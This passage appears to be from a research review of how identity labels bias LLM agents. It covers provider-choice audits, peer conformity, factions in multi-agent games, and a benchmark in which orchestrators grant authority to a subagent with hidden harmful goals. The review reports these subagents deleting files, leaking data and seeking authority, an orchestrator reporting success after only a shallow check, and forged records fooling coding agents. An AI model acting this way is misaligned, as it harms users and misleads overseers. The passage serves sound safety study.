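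Suppose the label effect λ is 0.4, the position effect π is 0.8 and two candidates are otherwise identical. The client picks the familiar provider 77% of the time when it is listed first and 40% of the time when it is listed second. An auditor who always listed it first would greatly overstate the label effect, while one who always listed it second would conclude that the label made the client less likely to choose it. If β is 0.2 for each percentage point of success rate, the label is worth λ/β, or two percentage points. This ratio is often more informative than λ alone because it shows how much lower a familiar provider's success rate can be while the client still picks it half the time.

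Bo and colleagues used a related regression in a study of eight models. Each model saw ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, and had to bet on the better predictor. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. According to the fitted coefficients, on a typical task the smaller models chose the better predictor about 78% of the time when it was the algorithm, but only 31% when it was the human. For the larger models, the figures were 97% and 68%. The label therefore affected the choice even when the prompt contained evidence of which predictor was better.

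The conditional logit assumes that a new candidate draws choices from the others in proportion to their shares, which is wrong if the new candidate is almost a copy of one of them. An auditor should therefore avoid lists with near-duplicates or use a model that allows for them.

To rank many providers, an auditor can show the client two at a time and fit the Bradley–Terry model. The model gives each provider a strength s, and the client picks provider i over provider j with probability s(i) / (s(i) + s(j)). If the client picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the strengths are 2.25, 1.5 and 1, and the client should pick A over C about 69% of the time. If the client instead picks A and C equally often in a direct test, a single ranking does not describe its choices. Ten providers make 45 pairs, but the auditor can skip some as long as the remaining comparisons connect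 all ten. Testing all 45 pairs separately at the 5% significance level would produce about two positive results by chance, so the auditor has to correct for the number of tests.

### Taste, accurate belief or mistaken belief

Neither model explains why a label matters. To find out, the auditor can ask the client what success rate it expects from each provider, measure the real rates, and then have the client choose again with those rates in the prompt. Bohren and colleagues used a similar method with human employers.

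| Cause of the label effect | Expected rates against real rates | Choice once the real rates are known |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief | They match | Stays about the same |
| Mistaken belief | They differ | Moves to what the rates justify |
| Taste | They may match | Still favours one name beyond what the rates justify |

Mistaken beliefs, a real difference in quality and a taste for the known name can all contribute to the same preference. Suppose the client picks the known provider over the unknown one 85% of the time and expects success rates of 0.95 and 0.80, while the real ones are 0.95 and 0.93. With the real rates in the prompt, it picks the known provider 60% of the time. With the same rates under invented names, it picks the better provider 55% of the time. Mistaken beliefs then account for 25 of the 35 percentage points above an even split, and the real difference in quality accounts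 for 5. The remaining 5 look like taste, though they would also appear if the client did not fully believe the rates it was shown.

An audit can test for taste more simply by using meaningless labels such as "Group Blue". The label is unrelated to reliability, so quality can't justify a preference for it. However, this test can't tell us anything about real providers, since a client may have good reasons to prefer one of them.

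### Stated trust and actual choices

What a model says about whom it trusts may not predict what it does. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, tried to make one copy of a model trust another, for example through friendly small talk or by telling it that the two were long-term partners. They then measured trust with a psychological questionnaire, with games in which the model could invest money with its partner, and by checking whether it gave up an opinion when the partner argued against it, using the same arguments every time.

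When Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025, the trust-building methods that raised questionnaire scores were not the ones that raised investment or made the models easier to persuade. Across methods, the correlations between these three measures ranged from low to strongly negative. Small talk combined with a trusting instruction, for example, worked best for persuasion but worst for investment. Newer models may differ, but the result is a good reason to measure the decision that matters, such as where the money went.

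Bo and colleagues found a similar mismatch. When asked for ratings from 1 to 100, all eight models from 2024 gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms, by 5 to 31 points on average, but most of them favoured the algorithm when betting. The researchers repeated the study in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5. The average gap in stated trust had almost disappeared, more ratings favoured the algorithm, and the newer models mostly bet on the better predictor. An audit of one version of a model can therefore be out of date after an upgrade.

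### Reports that a model discards

Averages can conceal unequal treatment when a model sometimes refuses to judge. Arnold and colleagues built a game to detect this. One urn holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue, and the model has to work out which urn a chip came from. Another participant also draws a chip and reports its colour, truthfully 80% of the time, though the model isn't told that figure. The model then states how reliable it thinks the reporter is. An answer of 0.5 means it considers the report worthless, because it thinks the report is as likely to be false as true.

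Models gave exactly 0.5 quite often and almost never a number just above it, which suggests that they were declining to judge and not expressing mild distrust. The smaller of two OpenAI models, at high reasoning effort, did this for 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it did judge, it gave the Black reporters slightly more credit, 0.85 against 0.81. If π is the share of reports a model declines to judge and d the average reliability it gives the rest, then

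overall reliability = (1 − π) × d + π × 0.5.

This comes to 0.69 for Black reporters and 0.78 for white ones. An auditor who left out the refusals would see a small advantage for Black reporters instead of a clear disadvantage.

Differences in refusals and ratings can cancel out in an overall average. The same model declined to judge a Black male professor 27% of the time and a white one 10% of the time, yet both averaged 0.77 overall. The formula implies that when the model did give a judgment, it rated the Black professor at about 0.87 and the white professor at about 0.80. An auditor would see these differences only by reporting refusals separately.

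Not every model showed this pattern. The larger OpenAI model declined to judge white reporters somewhat more often, and Claude Opus 5 never declined. The reporters were also people, not agents. Still, a client might similarly drop a bid from an unfamiliar provider before comparing it with the others, so an auditor should count "no decision" as an outcome.

### Who receives each action

*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) describes simulations in which 20 agents interacted for 500 turns. Each agent belonged to one of two made-up groups, Kappa or Tilon. On its turn, an agent could compliment, cooperate with, criticise or gossip to a randomly chosen partner, offer it an alliance, or stay neutral. Lee ran 20 simulations per condition with each of six small open models.

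The agents treated both groups alike when the labels were hidden, but every model favoured its own group when they were visible. No model criticised or gossiped more than before. An audit that only counted compliments and criticisms would have found almost nothing, because the Llama model's overall mix of actions shifted by at most 0.6 percentage points, even though its compliments were 11.9 points more common towards its own group.

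A table of actions by recipient would reveal this bias, and so would a relabelling test. Lee describes it as invisible to standard audits of action logs, which is true of audits that count only the types of action. The simulation assigned each agent's partner at random, so the results don't show whom the agents would have hired. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

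### Wording, repeated runs and signs of a test

The wording of the task can reverse a result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models in a simulated recruitment task favoured non-white candidates when the job advertisement used inclusive language, and penalised them when it used coded language about cultural fit. An auditor who tested only one advertisement could have reported a bias in either direction. Arnold and colleagues found that translation also mattered. When the smaller models dismissed a report, they often mentioned the reporter's identity if the English prompt had said "Black", but never if the Spanish one had said "negro". Advice to be careful can also widen the gap between groups in percentage points. After a warning that reports were sometimes inaccurate, one model's refusals rose from 34% to 72% for Black reporters and from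 13% to 37% for white ones.

Running one prompt 400 times does not give 400 independent observations, because the answers share whatever is peculiar to that prompt. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked that their result held when they allowed for correlation between decisions by the same employer, or about the same first name. In an audit of an AI agent, the correlated decisions are usually those made in the same scenario. If an auditor runs each scenario m times and the correlation between its runs is ρ, the audit needs about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many trials as it would if the runs were independent. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.7 times as many.

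Some auditors use another model to read the transcripts and decide whether the client trusted a candidate. That judge may have the same bias as the client, especially if it sees the provider's name. Recording which agent the client called is safer. Where that is impossible, the auditor can remove the names before judging and have people check a sample. The client's own explanation is not a good substitute, because Arnold and colleagues found the same justification next to reliability ratings from 0.5 to 1.0.

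A client may also recognise an experiment and behave more fairly than usual. Two cards that are identical except for their names are an obvious clue. It is less conspicuous to use cards that differ in ordinary ways and rotate the labels between them. The auditor can also compare the results with the company's real logs, although agreement would be only weak evidence that the client did not notice the experiment.

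### An audit of an agent that hires agents

The company could audit its own payment client in the following way.

1. Choose the outcomes before the first run. The main one is which payment agent the client calls. Also record how much it sends, whether it asks for a test first, and whether it makes no choice. If a small loss of quality is acceptable in return for a familiar name, write down how much.

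2. Collect at least 385 realistic payment requests with different amounts and countries. For each, write two cards of similar quality in the style of real cards, and vary the quality from weak to strong across requests. As Escudé and colleagues note, the researcher in a correspondence study decides which applications employers see, so a result from unusual cards may not apply to the market.

3. Pick one card in each pair at random as the target. In the baseline arm, both cards carry invented company names. In the other arms, the target carries the known provider's name, the unknown provider's name, or no name. Ask a separate copy of the model what it associates with each name, in case an invented one resembles a real company.

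4. Rotate the order of the cards and run the client in its normal harness, with a simulated payment tool that looks like the real one. Start each run with an empty memory.

5. Set the sample size. Since the target is random, the client should choose it 50% of the time in the baseline arm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

 n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385 trials.

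Detecting a rise to 55% would take about 1,560 trials. These figures assume one run per request. With ten runs per request and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same request, the 385 trials needed become about 1,425. Using every request in every arm offsets some of that increase, because differences between requests partly cancel out. New requests are usually a better use of money than more repeats.

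6. Compare the arms, counting the runs without a choice. Then fit a conditional logit with terms for quality, label and position, and calculate the uncertainty by request instead of by run. Check whether the label effect changes sign between weak and strong cards, and whether the client responds equally to better quality under each name. If it doesn't, apply Neumark's correction before calling the gap a penalty.

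7. If there is an effect, ask fresh copies of the client what success rate they expect from each provider. Measure the real rates with test transfers, put them in the prompt and run the arms again. Include an arm that shows the same rates under invented names.

8. Repeat a smaller version with two or three other wordings of the instructions, and whenever the company changes the client's model. If the label is worth two percentage points of success, then at stakes of 10 euros to gain and 90 to lose, the client may give up as much as 2 euros per transfer for the name.

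## Do models judge a peer's answer by who is said to have given it?

Researchers have run relabelling tests on models that answer questions alongside other agents, vote with them or rate their statements. These experiments don't involve hiring, but they show the effect a label alone can have on how a model uses what a peer says. As in any audit, the possible causes include accurate belief, mistaken belief and taste. Role-play is another possible cause in language models. If a prompt presents the model or a speaker as a member of some group, the model may answer as it expects such a member would.

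### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often went along with a group that had plainly misjudged the length of a line. Soffer and colleagues adapted his experiment for 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks ranged from comparing lines drawn in text characters to science and logic questions. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it was given the question again, without its first answer but with the answers of seven peers. The peers were scripted to all choose the same wrong option and give no reasons. The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model adopted the peers' answer.

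Without labels, the conformity rate was 13.3%. The researchers then told the model which group it belonged to and labeled each peer's answer with a group. Conformity averaged 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to the other group. The conformity rate without labels fell to 6.7% when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step.

| Label | Own group | Other group | Own group, with reasoning | Other group, with reasoning |
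|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colour | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

The arbitrary colours produced the largest gap. Accurate statistical discrimination can't explain this, since the colours are meaningless. Taste or role-play could, and so could a mistaken belief, for instance if the model assumes that a prompt would only mention groups that differ in some relevant way. Soffer and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from training text, which is full of people who trust insiders and doubt outsiders. They did not ask the models to estimate each group's accuracy, which would have helped to separate these causes.

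The result for model families is harder to interpret, because the other family was always GPT. A Llama model, for example, saw a majority of Llama models or of GPT models, but never a majority of Gemma models. The fall from 13.3% to 6.9% could reflect distrust of other families in general or a reaction to GPT in particular. An accurate belief about quality would probably have raised the figure, since OpenAI's models were generally stronger than the small open models in the test.

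The increase for the model's own family was not statistically significant because of one small Llama model, which conformed 40.8% of the time without labels and less often under every label. Without that model, the increase is 4.4 percentage points and significant, but leaving out a model after seeing its results weakens the evidence. The researchers also didn't correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons.

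A human majority had about as much influence as an unlabelled one, perhaps because the models assumed unlabelled participants were human. An own-group majority increased the models' conformity much less than it increased people's in a 1990 study with the same design. In that study, conformity rose from 32% to 58% with an own-group majority and fell to 8% with an out-group one.

### A correct answer from an outsider

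In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Among the models, an unlabelled ally made no significant difference on average. A labelled ally from the same group as the wrong majority also made little difference. But conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4% when the model's own group was wrong and an outsider was right. It fell from 7.6% to 5.2% when outsiders were wrong and a member of the model's own group was right.

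In the first case, an outsider's correct answer made the model more likely to be wrong, which is hard to reconcile with any reasonable belief about quality. That answer replaced one of the seven wrong ones, so the evidence for the wrong option became weaker. Even a model that ignored the outsider would have had only six votes for the wrong option instead of seven. The outsider's answer would count against the option it supported only if the model expected outsiders to do worse than chance. It seems more likely that labels are more noticeable when they differ than when everyone has the same one.

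The same thing happened, to a smaller extent, when AI peers were wrong and a single human was right. Conformity was 20.0% with the human and 17.4% without. Soffer and colleagues worry about cases where several AI reviewers approve a code change, a human reviewer then objects, and an AI agent decides which comments to act on.

### What reasoning removes

When the models reasoned step by step, on average neither an own-group nor an out-group majority had a significantly different effect from an unlabelled one, and the harmful effect of a correct outsider disappeared. Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning suppresses most effects of identity. This is broadly right, but the two majorities still differed significantly when compared directly, by 2.4 percentage points, down from 9.1 without reasoning. The gap persisted for colours and model families and became insignificant only for AI and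 human peers. With reasoning, an own-group majority was about 1.4 times as persuasive as an out-group one, down from 2.2 times.

The models came from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and 3, and Qwen 2.5 series. They are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which usually reason before they answer. The reasoning columns of the table may therefore be the better guide to how current agents behave, except where an operator turns reasoning off to save money.

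### Sharing a label with the peers

In a further experiment without reasoning, Soffer and colleagues labelled the peers as safety-audited or safety-aligned, or as lacking that credential. When the prompt left out the model's own status, models conformed to a wrong majority 19.6% of the time if the majority had the credential and 6.2% if it didn't. This is consistent with models treating the credential as a sign of better answers, although a safety audit shows little about whether an agent can solve a logic puzzle, and the prompt gave no evidence for the claim.

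The researchers also kept the peers' labels fixed and changed only the model's own. A majority without the credential persuaded models with the credential 2.9% of the time and models without it 11.8% of the time. Beliefs about the peers' quality can't easily explain this difference, because the peers were the same in both cases. Taste or role-play also fits the results better than self-doubt does. If models without the credential had leaned more on others because they doubted their own answers, they should also have conformed more to a majority with the credential, but they conformed less (18.9% compared with 23.5%).

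It is less clear that models show favouritism when the groups differ in background. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned personas to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B and had one peer offer a wrong answer. In all 18 combinations of model and question set, the models accepted the wrong answer more often from a peer with a similar persona, by 2.0 to 11.6 percentage points. In one sample prompt, the model is a software engineer, the similar peer is a data scientist and the dissimilar peer is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. The data scientist's answer may well deserve more weight on a technical question. The prompt also tells the model to be the engineer, so some role-play is to be expected.

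### Opinions from a person from China

A stated source can also change whether a model agrees with an opinion. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral each write 50 statements on each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns, health care and Taiwan's sovereignty. All four models then rated their agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from the United States, France or China, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models along with its country.

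When no source was given, average agreement was mostly above 90%. Attributing a statement to "a person" or to an unnamed language model changed each model's average by less than one percentage point. Mistral's agreement fell by 0.85 points for statements attributed to a language model, while o3-mini's rose by 0.6. Three of the four models agreed slightly less with a statement when the prompt named them as its author, and only o3-mini agreed slightly more, so the models did not generally favour their own work.

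The label "a person from China" had by far the largest effect. It lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.2 points across all topics and by 24.4 points on politics and international relations. On those political topics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's fell by 4.5 points, but the change was not statistically significant.

What Germani and Spitale call an anti-Chinese bias varied by topic, whereas a plain dislike of Chinese people should lower agreement on every topic. Attribution had no visible effect on environmental topics. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral agreed about one point more with statements attributed to a Chinese person, and somewhat less with those attributed to an American. On health care, the American label lowered agreement, especially Grok 2's.

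DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China, explaining that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal health care fell from 95% to 0% when the statement was attributed to an American, on the grounds that it didn't match the American system. Germani and Spitale infer that the models expect people to share their government's position and then judge the statement from that position. The models seem to be role-playing a stereotype and rating whether the opinion suits the speaker, although the prompt asked whether they themselves agreed. Beliefs about the speaker's credibility are unlikely to explain these drops, since people aren't usually less credible for disagreeing with their government.

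Ratings without a source were already so high that they had much more room to fall than to rise, so the study could detect penalties far more easily than favouritism.

### Labels that split a group

Labels can also affect whom agents cooperate with. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) placed 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five open model families in two games that the whole group wins or loses together. In the election game, the agents have 20 rounds to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the exclusion game, they remove one agent at a time, each by a vote of about two thirds, until the number left is no larger than the smallest family's starting size. In each round, every agent votes, then sends its vote and a message to two peers it chooses. Neither game rewards an agent for helping its own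 family.

The researchers ran both games with no labels, with true family names, with shuffled family names and with colours. To detect factions, they drew a network of the agents in each run. The link from agent A to agent B is the share of A's messages to B after which B voted the same way as A. If A writes to B four times and B then votes the same way three times, the link is 0.75. They checked whether links were stronger between agents with the same label. Pairs that never exchanged a message counted as zero, so the measure reflects both whom agents write to and whom they follow.

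An algorithm also clustered the agents by how often their votes had matched in this way, without using the labels. The researchers scored how well the clusters fit the labels, from about 0 for a chance fit to 1 for a perfect one. They reported a faction only when both measures passed their statistical tests.

Factions formed in every experiment with visible labels and in none without them. Scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 without labels. With true family names, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in the election game and from 0.55 to 0.76 in the exclusion game.

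Shuffling the family names tested whether agents grouped by label or because agents running on the same model reason alike. After the shuffle, an agent running on Qwen might be called "a Gemma agent" in its own prompt and in every other agent's list. The clusters followed the announced names, with scores of 0.18 to 0.35 in the election game and 0.55 to 0.69 in the exclusion game. They matched the real families only weakly, at 0.03 to 0.13, except in the smallest groups with unequal families, where the shuffled and real groups inevitably overlapped. An agent could therefore gain a faction's support just by carrying its label. When asked which family they belonged to, models with a false name repeated it in 78% of their answers.

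Colours produced factions too, with scores as high as 0.95 in the exclusion game, so a family's reputation isn't needed.

Del Giudice and colleagues also checked whether writing style revealed the agents' model families. They calculated how predictable each message was to the models that the other agents ran on. Messages were slightly more predictable to models of the same real family, whether or not the labels were visible or true. This small, stable difference can't explain factions that appear when labels are shown and form around those labels even when they are false. Models may still favour familiar writing in other settings.

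The transcripts contain signs that agents voted for different reasons. One agent that ran on Qwen but was labeled GPT wrote that supporting a Qwen candidate "weakens our collective influence", which suggests group loyalty. Another voted for a fellow Qwen agent because "Qwen models are usually reliable", which is a belief about quality. These excerpts may not be typical, because the researchers selected them.

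The games may also encourage factions. The list distinguishes agents only by a number and a label, so the label is an obvious way to decide whom to work with. In the election, agents are also told that the leader will speak for the group to humans, which may make them care about who represents them. Factions might be weaker where agents have different jobs or track records to go by, or where they lose something by favouring a peer.

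### What factions cost

The researchers repeated the election game with difficult science questions from the GPQA-Diamond test. In this version, the group submits its elected leader's answer. The table compares runs with true family names to runs with no labels.

| Game and number of agents | Success without labels | Success with labels | Extra rounds | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election, 9 | 100% | 96% | 42% | 76% |
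| Election, 12 | 99% | 86% | 46% | 82% |
| Election, 25 | 99% | 84% | 38% | 86% |
| Exclusion, 9 | 100% | 89% | 16% | 37% |
| Exclusion, 12 | 83% | 50% | 9% | 35% |
| Exclusion, 25 | 8% | 0% | – | 14% |
| Science questions, 9 | 82% | 75% | 31% | 10% |
| Science questions, 12 | 72% | 64% | 15% | 9% |

In the election and exclusion games, groups with labels used on average 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens, the units of text a model produces. Their average success rate fell from 96% to 81%. That average excludes the exclusion game with 25 agents, which hardly any group won.

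The voting rules help explain this problem. There are nine agents, three from each family, and a leader needs seven votes, so no family can elect one without support from both of the others. If each family backs its own candidate, the vote is deadlocked until enough agents switch their votes.

Factions can also spread a wrong answer. In one run with science questions, a Qwen agent had the right answer but backed a second Qwen agent that had the wrong one. It wrote to two Qwen peers, received the wrong answer from both and adopted it in the next round. The group later elected the second agent and submitted the wrong answer.

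### Hiding the labels

The obvious remedy is to hide from agents which family their peers belong to. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that the orchestrator keep this information for assigning work and for later audits, while the agents see only the abilities relevant to the task. This takes almost no extra work, and it removed the factions entirely in their games. Lei and colleagues also reduced favouritism by hiding the peers' personas. Telling agents to judge each answer on its merits and ignore any similarity to the peer reduced it too, but this depends on how well the model follows the instruction. Soffer and colleagues suggest that each agent commit to an answer before seeing any others, so that labels can't influence its first judgement.

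Hiding a label also hides any real information it carries. The orchestrator can avoid much of this loss by measuring each agent's accuracy and weighting the answers itself, without showing the names to the other agents.

Hiding labels from peers works best in a closed pool, because in an open ecosystem an agent can announce its model family in its first message. It also doesn't stop the orchestrator from reacting to the labels when it decides which subagent may save an edit.

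## Does a displayed identity decide which agent is allowed to act?

An orchestrator weighs its subagents' answers and also decides which of them may run software or change files. Mao and colleagues used TrustFork, a benchmark of 1,890 tasks, to study how orchestrators grant these permissions. In each task, an orchestrator manages four subagents, one of which has a harmful goal. The labels the orchestrator sees may be false.

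### One harmful subagent among four

The tasks come from 30 scenarios of ordinary computer work, such as freeing disk space or summarising a web page. Each contains a trap, and an agent that falls for it may delete or alter files, leak data or leave untrusted software installed. The orchestrator can't touch the files itself, so a subagent it has authorised makes every change. One subagent has private instructions to ignore the risk, pursue the attacker's aim or seek authority. The other three work for the user and may notice the trap.

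Each scenario has 63 tasks, one for each combination of three harmful goals, three consultation rules and seven ways of presenting the subagents. Depending on the rule, the orchestrator may consult any number of subagents, must consult exactly two, or must consult all four. The roster either hides the subagents' identities or shows their model names, their tiers, or whether they belong to the orchestrator's model family. Each of these labels has a true and a false version. The false versions swap two subagents' model names, reverse every tier, or reverse which subagents are shown as belonging to the family.

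The eight orchestrators were a stronger and a cheaper model from each of the GPT, Kimi, GLM and Minimax families. All eight ran in a harness called OpenCode, and four also ran in OpenClaw and four in Pi, for a total of 16 systems. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid, meaning that the orchestrator had consulted the required number of subagents.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded the runs. Two experts re-scored a blinded sample of 96, and a third settled their disagreements. On the eight main measures, the weighted kappa between the grader and the experts was 0.70 to 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly good, but for most measures the grader saw the same labels as the orchestrator and might share its bias. The experts' sample can't show whether it does, because the researchers balanced the sample by harness, type of attack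 and outcome, but not by label.

### Four stages of authority

Mao and colleagues divide a subagent's authority into four stages:

- **Scope:** the subagent receives work.
- **Verification:** the orchestrator trusts it to check work.
- **Adoption:** the orchestrator takes its advice.
- **Execution:** its response governs a change to the files or system.

A subagent can have one kind of authority without the others. In one run with reversed family labels, the orchestrator's real relative only inspected a clean-up tool, while an outsider presented as a relative ran it. A third subagent checked the result after the deletion.

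The table shows how often the harmful subagent gained authority under true and false labels in OpenCode. A dash marks a comparison without exact published figures.

| Harmful subagent | Family, true → reversed | Model name, true → swapped | Tier, true → reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called first | – | 21.9% → 33.5% | 12.3% → 33.9% |
| Receives work | 62.3% → 77.7% | 64.2% → 79.1% | – |
| Has its advice adopted | 55.4% → 70.4% | 56.2% → 70.8% | – |
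| Governs execution | 18.1% → 25.3% | – | 14.6% → 18.5% |

The largest reported difference is in how often the orchestrator obtained the harmful subagent's risky response. The reported rate was 25.9% with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed ones. The 25.9% can't be an ordinary share of all tasks, and Mao and colleagues do not give the base or definition they used. With true labels, orchestrators adopted the harmful subagent's advice in 55.4% of tasks, and they could not have adopted advice they never obtained. About a third of the tasks also required the orchestrator to consult all four subagents, so it should have heard from the harmful one in at least that many. The increases of 15 percentage points in receiving work and 7 in governing execution are a better guide to the size of the difference.

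### Did the labels cause the difference?

TrustFork's comparison of true and false labels does not isolate the effect of the label, because the pool of subagents can change too. Some pools consist of four copies of one model, either the orchestrator's own or the model from the other tier of its family. Others combine one of those two models with three from other families. Each of the 63 tasks in a scenario has a fixed pool, but a task with true labels may have a different pool from its counterpart with false labels. The harmful subagent's position in the list can also change.

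Mao and colleagues present three pairs of runs as examples of a label shifting authority, and all three have this problem. In the model-name example, the roster swapped the names of subagents B and C, but the harmful subagent was D in one run and A in the other. In the tier example, all four subagents had the same tier label within each run, so the label could not single out the harmful one. In the family example, the result was the opposite of what a preference for relatives would predict. The harmful subagent received only inspection work when true labels showed it as a relative, but it was allowed to install software when false labels showed all four subagents as outsiders.

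The overall tier results suggest that these side effects can be large. Every pool contains models of a single tier, so all four subagents in a task have the same tier label, true or reversed. The orchestrator can't use that label to choose among them, yet it called the harmful subagent first almost three times as often when the tiers were reversed. If the researchers had spread the harmful goal evenly over the four positions in the list, both figures would be close to 25%. Position is a likely explanation, since the orchestrator calls subagent A first in every appendix case that gives the order of calls. More runs would not solve the problem, because every scenario and system repeats the same combinations of labels, pools and positions.

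Position in the list could also explain part of the family and model-name results. Differences in the subagents' ability are a less likely explanation, because both kinds of false label increased the harmful subagent's work in all eight systems, even though a pool from the other tier is weaker than a strong orchestrator and stronger than a cheap one. The 15-point increase is best read as the combined effect of the label, the pool and the position in the list.

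Voting games run by Del Giudice and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that labels influence whose decisions agents adopt. The researchers measured how much probability each agent's model gave to a peer's vote just before the agent answered. When labels were visible, models gave more probability to the votes of peers from their own family. When the labels were shuffled, models favored the peers labeled as their own family, whatever family those peers really belonged to. However, the agents were choosing a leader, not giving anyone permission to change files.

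### Authority that persists after contradicting evidence

Orchestrators in TrustFork often acted on the risky response even when other evidence contradicted it, a finding that does not depend on comparing labels. Averaged over the 16 systems, they adopted the response or let it govern execution in 72.0% of such runs. The rate ranged from 48.0% for the stronger Minimax model in OpenClaw to 100% for the cheaper Kimi model in OpenCode.

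The rate is calculated only from runs in which some evidence contradicted the risky response, and such evidence was often missing. In OpenCode, nothing contradicted any subagent's response in 73.2% of tasks when the orchestrator chose how many subagents to consult, and in 48.8% when it consulted all four. Mao and colleagues classify 760 runs, or 2.7% of the total, as cases where authority persisted after contradiction. The average also gives every system equal weight, and they do not report how many runs each system's rate is based on, so the 100% may come from a small number of runs.

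The measure counts a run whether the contradiction came before or after the orchestrator acted, so an orchestrator that learned of the danger only after the files were gone would count the same as one that ignored a warning.

Adopting a response from the harmful subagent does not always cause harm either. In one run, the stronger Kimi model used the risky response as its main source but still refused the dangerous request. The two Kimi models had the highest rates of acting on contradicted advice in OpenCode, at 92% and 100%, but the lowest scores for final harm. Mao and colleagues warn that a low harm score can hide bad decisions. The results could also mean that these orchestrators used only the sound parts of a response.

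When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. In tasks with at least one unsafe response, orchestrators adopted unsafe advice less often when they consulted all four subagents (33.5%) than when they chose how many to consult (63.8%). But the share of tasks in which the risk reached the final state fell by only five points. One reason may be that the extra subagents added support for the risky response as well as objections to it. The share of tasks with supporting evidence rose from 39.0% to 64.5%, and the share with contradicting evidence rose from 16.2% to 35.2%.

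The timing of a correction seems to matter more than the number of opinions. When all four subagents had answered and contradicting evidence had arrived, the risk reached the final state in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it changed course afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. The researchers did not assign the timing at random, so the late corrections may have come from harder tasks.

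Mao and colleagues also conclude that a correction helps only when it comes from another model family. Orchestrators still preferred the risky response after 3.3% of corrections from another family and 24.0% of corrections from the same family. But orchestrators had consulted the harmful subagent first in 61.2% of the same-family cases, compared with 23.6% of the other cases. The difference may therefore reflect an earlier commitment to the harmful subagent.

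### What the harness passes on

An orchestrator can only act on a warning it receives. In TrustFork, the harnesses differed much more in which responses they returned than in how often the harmful subagent took control.

| Share of tasks | OpenCode | Pi | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator sees a safer response | 65.6% | 51.3% | 20.0% |
| Independent check before action | 46.8% | 37.0% | 19.0% |
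| Harmful subagent governs execution | 19.7% | 20.7% | 22.2% |
| Risk reaches the final state | 26.4% | 29.4% | 34.1% |

In one OpenClaw run, a subagent began to inspect untrusted software, but a rate limit kept its findings from reaching the orchestrator. Another subagent installed the software in the meantime. The orchestrator then reported success after confirming only that the files existed.

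The table partly reflects which models ran in each harness, because GPT and Kimi did not run in OpenClaw, and GLM and Kimi did not run in Pi. Only the two Minimax models ran in all three harnesses, and the safest harness was different for each. The cheaper one did more harm in OpenClaw than in the other two, while the stronger one did less. Even within OpenClaw, a safer response occurred in 61.0% of tasks for the stronger GLM model, compared with 7.0% for the cheaper Minimax model.

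A subagent can also leave out a warning when it summarises what it has read. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted forged records among genuine files and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, questions about them. When the orchestrator, Claude Opus 5, read the files itself, it accepted the false claim in 1 of 180 cases. When it had to rely on a weaker subagent, Claude Haiku 4.5, it accepted the claim in 75 of 180. It never accepted the claim when the subagent was another copy of Opus 5.

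Opus 5 noticed every time that the forged record lacked the usual details about its origin, but Haiku mentioned this in only 96 of its 180 reports. The orchestrator accepted the false claim after 21 of those 96 reports and after 54 of the other 84. It was therefore fooled less often when the report included the warning, but still more often than when it read the file itself. An orchestrator can also be fooled without delegating. In OpenAI's Codex, the orchestrator accepted another kind of forgery in 172 of 180 cases when it read the files alone.

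### Hiding identity, checking first or proving identity

Mao and colleagues tested three remedies with the stronger Minimax model as the orchestrator. The first replaced the subagents' identities with neutral labels and removed model names from their responses. The second required a read-only check before each change to the files. The third kept the identities visible but attested them, which meant checking each subagent's provider and model against a trusted record. The table gives the final harm score, from 0 to 100, and, in brackets, how many of the eight main measures improved.

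| Remedy | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide identity | 18.1 (7) | 14.4 (6) | 22.1 (7) |
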